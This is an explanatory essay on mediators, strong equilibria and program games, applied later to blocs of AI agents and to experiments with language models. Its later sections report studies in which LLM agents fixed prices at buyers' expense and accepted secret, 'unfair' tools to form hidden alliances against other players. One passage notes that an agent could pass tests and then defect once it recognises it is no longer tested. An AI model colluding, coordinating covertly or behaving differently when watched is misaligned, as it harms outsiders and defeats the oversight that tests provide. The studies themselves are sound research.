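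The core in the first result is based on the total payoff that each coalition can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do. In a symmetric game, it is nonempty exactly when no coalition can guarantee its members a higher average payoff than all n players can achieve together. The machine game meets this condition because the shortest average wait a group can guarantee its members is 10 minutes for one player, 6 for two and 4 for three.

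A mediator can use this condition. When everyone signs, it assigns the roles in the best outcome by lot, so that all players have the same expected payoff. When a coalition refuses to sign, the mediator has the signers play a lottery that limits the coalition's expected total to the amount it could have guaranteed itself. Such a lottery exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The coalition's expected payoff per member is then no higher than under the agreement, so at least one member does not gain.

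The mediator should also assign the roles in the punishment at random. Otherwise, two players might both gain on average by tossing a coin to decide which of them refuses, if the punishment favours the one who still signs.

The second result relies on divisibility and does not require a nonempty core. Suppose s divides n and a coalition of s players can guarantee itself some average payoff. All n players can then split into groups of s, each playing as the coalition would. Every group gets at least that average, so the best average for all n players is at least as high. The mediator described above therefore deters coalitions of size s.

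This argument needs only that each number from 1 to k divides n. That is always true when k! divides n, but it can also be true when k! does not. Tennenholtz says that when k! does not divide n, a game may or may not have a protected outcome. The argument shows that in some of these cases every symmetric game has one.

| Number of players | Largest coalition size covered by the k! condition | Largest size covered if each number up to k must divide n |
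|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 60 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 120 | 5 | 6 |

Tennenholtz points out that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5 factorial. Its members cannot give their votes to a mediator, but he suggests they could commit to following the mediator's algorithm.

A small game shows how adding or removing one player can matter. Each player picks a number from 1 to 100 and gets 1 if exactly one other player picks the same number, and 0 otherwise. With four players, a mediator can form two pairs, so everyone gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. With three players, only two can win at a time, so a fair lottery gives each of the three 2/3 on average. But two players can refuse to sign and secretly agree on a random number. The mediator picks that number for the third player with probability only 1/100, so the two get 0.99 each on average.

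The mediator could instead name players 1 and 2 as permanent winners. That agreement would be safe from deviations by pairs, because every pair includes a winner, who cannot gain, but player 3 would always get nothing. In the majority game, where a pair can also choose how to split its winnings, no agreement is safe even with a mediator.

### Players with different burdens

The lottery works less well when players are not interchangeable. Davis and colleagues study jobs of different sizes, where the delay on each machine is proportional to its load, the total size of the jobs on it. In one of their examples, the jobs have sizes 1 and about 2.41. The delay on the fast machine equals its load, and the delay on the slow machine is about 3.83 times its load.

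If both jobs use the fast machine, each has a delay of 3.41. Moving the small job to the slow machine would reduce the total delay, weighted by job size, from 11.7 to 9.7. But the small job's own delay would rise to 3.83, so its owner would refuse to sign. The mediator could compensate the owner by sometimes sending the large job to the slow machine instead, but this adds as much to the total delay as it removes.

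The best outcome with a mediator therefore has about 21% more delay than the best possible outcome. Davis and colleagues prove that this is the largest gap for two jobs and two machines when delays are proportional to load. If delays can rise with load in any way, then in some games the mediator cannot improve on an ordinary Nash equilibrium. These limits arise even when only single players can deviate, and allowing coalitions to deviate as well can only tighten them.

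### Mediators that see what the others do

A mediator is more powerful if it can see the actions of players who refuse to sign before it moves for those who did. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, studies mediators with different amounts of this information. A mediator could, for instance, sit on a network router that every player's action has to pass through. It cannot change the actions of players who haven't signed, but it can see them and respond.

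In the three-player number game, this is enough to make the fair lottery safe. If two players refuse to sign and both pick 57, the mediator also picks 57 for the third player, so all three numbers match and everyone gets 0. If the two pick different numbers, the mediator picks a third number, and again nobody wins. A routing mediator would also protect the agreement in the guessing game, as would a program that predicts the pair's actual choices.

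In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe a large class of games, called minimally fair, in which all players have the same actions and any two players who choose the same action get the same payoff. The players may still differ. For example, a game in which jobs of different sizes choose machines is minimally fair if all jobs on a machine have the same delay. In every minimally fair game, a routing mediator can make the max-min fair outcome a strong equilibrium. This is the outcome in which the lowest payoff is as high as possible.

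If a coalition refuses to sign, the mediator picks one of its members and has every signer copy that member's action. The signers then get the same payoff as the member they copy. If every member of the coalition had gained, every player would have more than the lowest payoff under the agreement. That is impossible, because the agreement already made the lowest payoff as high as possible.

This works because of fairness, but fairness can reduce efficiency. In the example with jobs of sizes 1 and 2.41, the max-min fair outcome is for both to use the fast machine, which the players would have done anyway.

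Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz also consider a stronger requirement than strong equilibrium, which they call an equilibrium in group dominant strategies. Signing must be the best choice for every group whatever the other players do, even if some of them don't sign. The mediator in Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma achieves this. For instance, if the other player cooperates without signing, the mediator defects for the signer, who gets 6. But Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that the prisoner's dilemma is in a sense the only game in which a mediator can achieve such an equilibrium without seeing the non-signers' actions. Even a routing mediator cannot achieve one in general for job scheduling or for games in which one player's gain is another's loss.

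A mediator can do more if it also has money. In Tennenholtz's example, two players each choose a fast or a slow service provider. The fast one gives a player 6 if they are alone on it and 3 if both choose it, and the slow one gives 4 alone and 2 if shared. The mediator promises to pay player 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and player 2 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and the slow one is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so they choose different providers and the mediator pays nothing.

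A mediator can use promises of this kind to turn an outcome into an equilibrium in group dominant strategies at no cost if and only if the outcome is already a strong equilibrium. By combining payments with routing, it can do the same for the max-min fair outcome of any minimally fair game.

These results assume that the players cannot pay each other. In the example, both players could choose the fast provider and collect the 10. Player 1 would have 13 instead of 6, and player 2 would have 3 instead of 4. If player 1 then gave 2 of its 13 to player 2, both would gain at the mediator's expense.

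### Laboratory groups with a conditional agreement

Gürdal and colleagues tested whether people would sign up with a mediator. Their subjects were 96 undergraduates at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, who played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each player had 20 points per round, and each point contributed gave 0.4 points to every member of the group.

In every round, players decided whether to consent to a joint agreement and how much to contribute if it failed. The agreement took effect only if all four consented. In 12 groups it required each player to contribute all of their 20 points, and in the other 12 it required 10 points each.

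| | Agreement to contribute 20 | Agreement to contribute 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Players who consented | 93% | 81% |
| Rounds in which all four consented | 93 of 120 | 56 of 120 |
| Payoff per player when all consented | 32 | 26 |
| Average payoff when they did not | 21.8 | 23.7 |
| Average contribution per round, calculated from earnings | 16 | 8 |

In both versions, 5 of the 12 groups reached agreement in the first round. From the third round on, 9 to 11 of the groups with the full agreement reached it each round, while the other groups made no lasting progress. Gerber and colleagues used the same group size, endowment and return, and found that institutions formed in 57% of rounds when all four players had to join. The 78% here is higher, but the participants and procedures also differed.

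Gürdal and colleagues use the strong-equilibrium test to explain the gap between their two versions. Suppose players who consent contribute nothing if the agreement fails. The full agreement is then a strong equilibrium, for the same reason that the all-or-nothing programs are. The half agreement is not, because all four players could refuse it and contribute 20 each, raising each payoff from 26 to 32. No smaller group can gain by refusing, since even three players who contribute everything get only 24 each.

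But the move from the half agreement to voluntary full contribution isn't self-enforcing, because once all four contribute fully, any one of them can get 44 by keeping their points instead. The half agreement is therefore coalition-proof, and even semi-strong. If people disliked it because it isn't a strong equilibrium, they were objecting to a joint deviation that they could not have sustained.

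Gürdal and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that a partial agreement can be a strong equilibrium if the return on contributions is high enough. Whenever contributions raise the group's total payoff, all the players together do better by abandoning a partial agreement and contributing everything.

A simpler explanation for the difference in consent is that players had very little to lose by refusing the half agreement. Players who consented to it had set aside an average of 3.9 points to contribute if it failed. A lone holdout who kept everything would therefore get about 20 + 0.4 × 3 × 3.9 = 24.7, which is 1.3 less than under the agreement. Players who consented to the full agreement had set aside an average of 2.4 points, so a holdout would get about 22.9 instead of 32. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of group stability.

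Some players seemed to want the larger deal. Those who refused the half agreement chose to contribute 9.2 points on average, more than twice as much as those who consented, and Gürdal and colleagues interpret this as a signal that the group could do better. But the rules banned communication and each player decided alone, so the signals did not lead to a larger deal, and these contributions declined. The experiment tested only individual deviations. To test joint ones, the experimenters would have had to let two or three members of a group talk privately and submit their decisions together.

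Players also took time to learn how to protect themselves. The safest choice, which nobody could exploit, was to consent to the agreement but contribute nothing if it failed. About a fifth of the players with the full agreement chose this at the start, and a little over half did by the tenth round. A mediator that fixed the fallback contribution at zero would have made the punishment harsher from the start.

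### Agreements that do not need everyone

An agreement that requires everyone's consent fails if one person refuses. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) tests a mechanism in which each player chooses a number k and sends the message "I am willing to contribute if at least k players contribute in total", a simple case of Heitzig's commitment functions. Some participants knew that everyone valued the public good equally. Others had different valuations and did not know each other's. In both settings, contribution rates were significantly higher than when people just chose whether to contribute, and all the outcomes that settled down were efficient, as the theory predicted.

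An outcome can be efficient without everyone contributing. Gürdal and colleagues discuss one of Reischmann and Oechssler's examples, in which five players each have 1 unit and every contributed unit pays 0.4 to each player. If all five contribute, each gets 2. If three players will contribute only if there are three contributors, and the other two never contribute, the contributors get 1.2 each and the free-riders 2.2 each.

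Gürdal and colleagues describe full contribution as the only strong equilibrium here, but the outcome with two free-riders is also strong, as was the earlier outcome with one free-rider and a minimum of four. Either free-rider could get more than 2.2 only if the other, whose payoff would then fall to 1.6, began to contribute. The three contributors cannot gain on their own.

Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos extended the mechanism to a more general setting in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*. This line of work predicts behaviour by assuming that each player revises their own messages in response to what happened before. Its efficiency results are therefore about individual changes. Reischmann and Oechssler's experiments tested that prediction, but not what happens when several players agree on a change.

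### Mediators trained by reinforcement learning

In all these cases, a person wrote the mediator's rule. In 2023, researchers showed that a mediator can learn its rule by trial and error, alongside the agents. Each agent decides whether to let the mediator act for it, and the mediator then chooses actions for those that agreed. The mediator learns to raise the agents' total reward, subject to constraints that make it worthwhile for each agent to let the mediator act.

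These constraints compare what a single agent gets by signing and by staying out, so they don't guarantee safety against groups. In the three pirates example, a mediator could cooperate for whoever has signed, however many pirates stay out. This would satisfy every individual constraint but let a pair gain by staying out together, as the program that cooperates in response to changed code does. A mediator that defects for the remaining signers satisfies the same constraints and also deters the pair, but the constraints give no reason to choose it over the first.

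## Blocs of AI agents that recognise one another

Copies of one AI model may be able to predict each other without signing up with a mediator, because they share weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Whether this helps them at the expense of other agents depends on the game and on who can read their code.

### Ten agents, four of them copies

In the public goods game with ten players and r = 2, each unit in the pool returns 0.2 to every agent, so full contribution gives each agent 2. Agents 1 to 4 are copies of one model, and the other six are all different. If the six contribute unconditionally, the four can get 2.2 each by free-riding together, since four is below n/r = 5.

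Suppose first that all ten players can read each other's code and that all submit the all-or-nothing program. If the four copies rewrite theirs, the other six stop contributing. The four then get 1 each if they keep their units and 0.8 each if they contribute them. With the graded response, the six need to cut their contributions by only slightly more than a sixth to deter the four. Full contribution is a strong equilibrium whether or not the deviators are copies.

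As in the climate treaty, the four can still gain by committing before the others have written their programs. If they irrevocably publish programs that never contribute, the other six do best to contribute on condition that all six do. Each of the six then gets 1.2 instead of 1, and each of the four gets 2.2. A bloc of five could not count on this, because the remaining five would get only 1 each by contributing, the same as if none of them did.

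Now suppose that only the four can read one another's code. The other six cannot respond to what anyone submits, and nobody can respond to them. Each of the six gains 0.8 by keeping its unit, so full contribution is not even a program equilibrium. The four gain nothing from reading each other's code. They can free-ride without a mutual promise, and if they all promised to contribute, each would get only 0.8. All ten agents therefore keep their units and get 1 each.

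Mutual recognition becomes useful once the bloc is larger than n/r. With r = 3, the four copies get 1.2 each by contributing on condition that all four do. The other six free-ride on the bloc, keeping their units and getting 2.2 each.

The result is similar with r = 2 if the other six agents are copies of a second model and each family can read only its own code. The six contribute conditionally and get 1.2 each, while the four free-ride and get 2.2 each. No group can deviate in a way that makes all its members better off, because the four's average payoff falls with every unit they contribute, and the six cannot get more than 1.2 each without the four.

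Finally, suppose one owner controls all four copies and cares only about their total payoff, which is 8 under full contribution. Free-riding would raise the total to 8.8 if the other six kept contributing. If the six can read the owner's code, they stop contributing and the total falls to 4. If they cannot read it, they cannot respond to the free-riding.

| Who can read the code | What the four get by free-riding | Can the other six respond? | Is full contribution stable? |
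|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 each instead of 2 | yes | yes, against every group |
| Only the four, and only each other's | 2.2 each, as long as the six contribute | no | no |
| Everyone, and one owner controls the four | 4 in total instead of 8 | yes | yes, against every group |
| Nobody outside the bloc, and one owner controls the four | 8.8 in total, as long as the six contribute | no | no |

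Common ownership matters more in other games. A program that rewards betrayal, like the one that protected equal division in the majority game, cannot split a bloc with one owner. An owner will also sacrifice one agent's payoff if another agent gains more. The all-or-nothing programs still deter such a bloc from deviating because they reduce its total payoff if it does. An owner of six agents would contribute unconditionally, since each unit contributed would return 1.2 units to the six combined.

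### Why the same programs can fix prices

Full contribution in the public goods game benefits everyone, but in other agreements some of the agents coordinate to advance their own interests at the expense of the other participants. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, call this collusion, citing a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues.

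The victims may also be people who submit no program, like the consumers in the three-firm cartel example. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers to show how easily conditional code can support such a cartel. Each unit costs 1 to produce. If the firms compete, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per period. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20, but a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34.

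Suppose Lee's four firms submitted programs, which they do not actually do, and each program charged 2.05 if all four texts matched and 1.33 otherwise. A firm that deviated alone would earn 0.08. By Lee's demand formula, even three firms that deviated together would earn only about 0.10 each, so the cartel would be a strong equilibrium. It would raise the firms' combined profit by 0.48 per period and cost buyers 0.66.

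These programs work like the ones that fund a public good. The buyers' losses do not affect whether the programs' texts match, and whether an outcome is a strong equilibrium depends only on the players' payoffs. To tell the two kinds of cooperation apart, one has to add up the effects on everyone, including people who have no program in the game.

Some models of coalitions leave out effects on outsiders. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) treats how language models form teams as a hedonic game, in which each agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own coalition. This may suit teams that work on separate tasks, but it cannot represent a bloc that free-rides on other agents or takes their customers.

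### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can already play program games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tests how well they read strategic code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with all the other names scrambled as well. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

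Errors like these would matter more in larger groups. If an agent judges each program correctly 88% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all nine other programs in a group of ten correctly only about 32% of the time. An all-or-nothing test based on such judgements would often fail by accident.

In the second experiment, pairs of Kimi K2 agents wrote programs for ten rounds, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and relied more on the history of play after that.

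The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over the population.

All these games had two players, so they cannot show whether a group would rewrite its programs together. The paper leaves coalition-building to future work and gives the example of two agents that team up to outcompete a third.

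Formal proofs could make it safer to rely on another agent's code. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a pipeline of language models that proves how pairs of programs will act towards each other. The pipeline proved 40 of the 45 outcomes among nine programs in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The programs were designed for this kind of analysis, though, and are far simpler than a language model.

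### When agents know only part of the code

An agent may have only partial information about another agent, such as which model family it belongs to or how it behaved in some tests. Duclaux and colleagues study such cases in a two-player model and prove that some kinds of partial information are useless. If each player can always switch to a program that takes any action they choose but looks the same to the other player, the outcomes that programs can sustain without randomising are exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the base game.

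An agent can pass the tests and still defect in the actual game if it behaves well on the test inputs and can recognise when it is no longer being tested.

More informative signals can sustain cooperation. In simulations of eight programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues show how much information is needed. Each program receives a signal about its opponent and uses it to assign a probability to each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with exceeds a threshold, which the paper calls caution. Transparency ranges from 0, where the signal reveals nothing about the opponent's identity, to 1, where it reveals the exact program.

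| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5, with signals based on source code | 0.07 |
| 0.5, with signals based on behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8, with signals based on behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1, with either kind of signal | 1 |

With a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. This single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in proof length, which determines how some of the programs act. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but the pattern is less regular.

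If these results also hold for larger groups, copies of one model could be above the threshold with each other but below it with everyone else. They would then cooperate only within their bloc, as in the example where each family could read only its own code.

### Prices in groups of language models

Pricing experiments use larger groups, but the agents see each other's past prices, not each other's code. Lee tested four language models from different companies in four-firm markets, running each combination of models 20 times for 200 periods each. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions contained nothing about coordination or which models ran the other firms. The index in the table is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

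| Four firms run by | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The index is negative for GPT-5 nano because its prices were often so high that the firms lost customers. Four copies of the same model colluded successfully in some cases but not in others. The index averaged 0.31 in markets with a mixture of models and 0.40 in markets with four copies, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some mixtures seemed to raise collusion and others to lower it, but none of these effects was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

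These high prices do not depend on reliable punishment. Once prices had settled, the Claude and Gemini firms responded to a new price cut by lowering their own price only about a fifth of the time. A rival could therefore have gained by undercutting them, and some did on a small scale. In mixed markets, Gemini usually charged the highest price of the three colluding models and earned the least, while DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned the most.

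A similar pattern appears in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where five GPT-4 agents each chose how much their firm would produce. The four largest firms, which together held 95% of the market, kept the price high by producing less than in the Nash equilibrium. The smallest firm produced more than in the equilibrium and profited from the others' restraint, much like the lone free-rider when four of five players contribute.

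Prices also depend on the number of sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But Lee's four Claude firms kept their price more than 40% above the competitive level, so some models can keep prices high even with four sellers.

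Keppo and colleagues also varied how alike two sellers were. When one was patient and the other cared only about immediate profit, the price increase fell from 22% to 10%. When one had less data about past prices, the increase fell to 7%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the increase, which was 21%. Similar goals and information seem to matter more for collusion than identical weights.

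### Secret alliances and favouritism

Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents in two four-player games would join a bloc. An agent could accept a private communication channel or secret strategic advice and choose a partner to share it with. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused this offer but often accepted a version without the word "unfair" and other adversarial language. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern.

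The partner also had to agree to an alliance. GPT-4.1 always accepted the channel, but only 30% of its offers led to an alliance, mainly because it often chose Claude, which refused every invitation.

The researchers then had four small models play two games using the tools. In the first, a bluffing game, each player can challenge the previous player's claim about their cards. Once two agents had a private channel, they mostly stopped challenging, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. In the second, players share an orchard that produces apples only if someone cleans a river. After an alliance formed, the outsiders almost stopped cleaning and their scores levelled off. The outsiders did not know about the alliance, so they could not make their behaviour depend on it. The six agents who cannot read the bloc's code have the same problem.

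These alliances formed because someone offered the agents a tool, but agents may also favour one another simply because they share a label. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into groups that had to elect a leader or vote members out. The groups split along family lines in all 24 experiments where every agent had a visible family label, and in none of the 12 without labels. Labels lowered the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

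In half of the 24 experiments, the researchers shuffled the labels among the agents. The factions still followed the labels, so the agents were not recognising copies of themselves. A bloc that relies on labels is easy to infiltrate, since any agent can display the right one. Program equilibria avoid this because the programs check each other's code.

The voting games had no individual payoffs, so agents lost nothing by favouring their own family. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows that agents favour their group less when doing so leaves them worse off. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups repeatedly divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. When agents could not keep any points, a group label alone typically led them to give their own side about 6 points more. When they could keep points, the difference fell to about 2.

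Past behaviour had a larger effect. After ten rounds in which agents could see how others had treated each group, 11 of 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group by a further 3.5 to 8 points. This favouritism almost disappeared when Chen replaced the history with one in which both groups were treated equally, and it reversed when the agent's own group had favoured the other group. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism after live play, although Astra responded to a scripted history of divided groups.

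Even real copies of a model do not reliably cooperate when they know they are copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four copies of a model play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In some games the copies learned that they were playing against themselves, and in others only that they were playing against other AI agents. This information changed contributions significantly in 7 of 12 comparisons, but not always in the same direction. Learning that it was playing against itself led Claude Sonnet 4 to contribute up to 2.5 points more out of 10 when instructed to prioritise collective welfare, but led Llama 4 to contribute less when instructed to maximise its own payoff. Knowing that the others are copies does not commit a copy to cooperating, and a copy that expects the others to defect has a reason to defect as well.

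These experiments show that language models can form blocs and that blocs can harm outsiders, but not whether conditional code would stop them. None of the experiments tests the central case of the theory, in which several agents rewrite their programs together and outsiders' programs can read the new code.

### Do AI agents fit the model?

The case for using program games to study AI agents starts from the fact that software can be inspected. Critch and colleagues argue that software agents and institutions can increasingly see each other's internal workings. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model to see what it does in a given situation. Copies of a model are in an even better position, because each can predict the other from what it would do in the other's place. The tests of code reading and automated proof suggest that agents could also make good use of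 shorter programs.

A neural network's weights are much harder to interpret than the programs in the theory. Keppo and colleagues point out that even the best diagnostic methods cannot fully explain how a language model turns inputs into outputs. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains before their results apply to large neural networks. Critch and colleagues argue that if designers cannot foresee how their agents will act in even a single game, it makes little sense to assume that the designers are in equilibrium.

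An agent's behaviour also depends on more than its weights. Companies add their own prompts and data, and they update their systems at different times. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, a change of wording made Claude Sonnet 4.5 go from always refusing the private channel to always accepting it. Someone who had read only the weights, or tested the model with a different prompt, could have predicted the wrong choice.

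Memory and chance add to the uncertainty. Lee's agents carried short notes, hidden from their rivals, from one period to the next. Every market with four DeepSeek firms used the same model and instructions, yet half settled near the competitive price and half at higher prices. Copies with identical weights can therefore act differently. An owner can also replace a copy after others have inspected it.

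The theory fits best when a language model writes a short program that then acts in its place. The model's prompt and memory no longer matter once it has submitted the program, as long as a trusted system runs the same version that the others read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* uses this arrangement. The theory fits much less well when the model makes each decision itself, unless the other agents can also inspect its prompt, memory and updates.

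Partial access is likely to be uneven, since agents from one company may share weights, prompts and records that outsiders cannot see. They would then have the same advantage as the bloc whose members can read only one another's code. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model identities from agents to prevent factions, and Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that limiting shared data can weaken price-fixing. In the public goods game, however, hiding the code also prevents outsiders from responding to free-riders, so full contribution is no longer stable.
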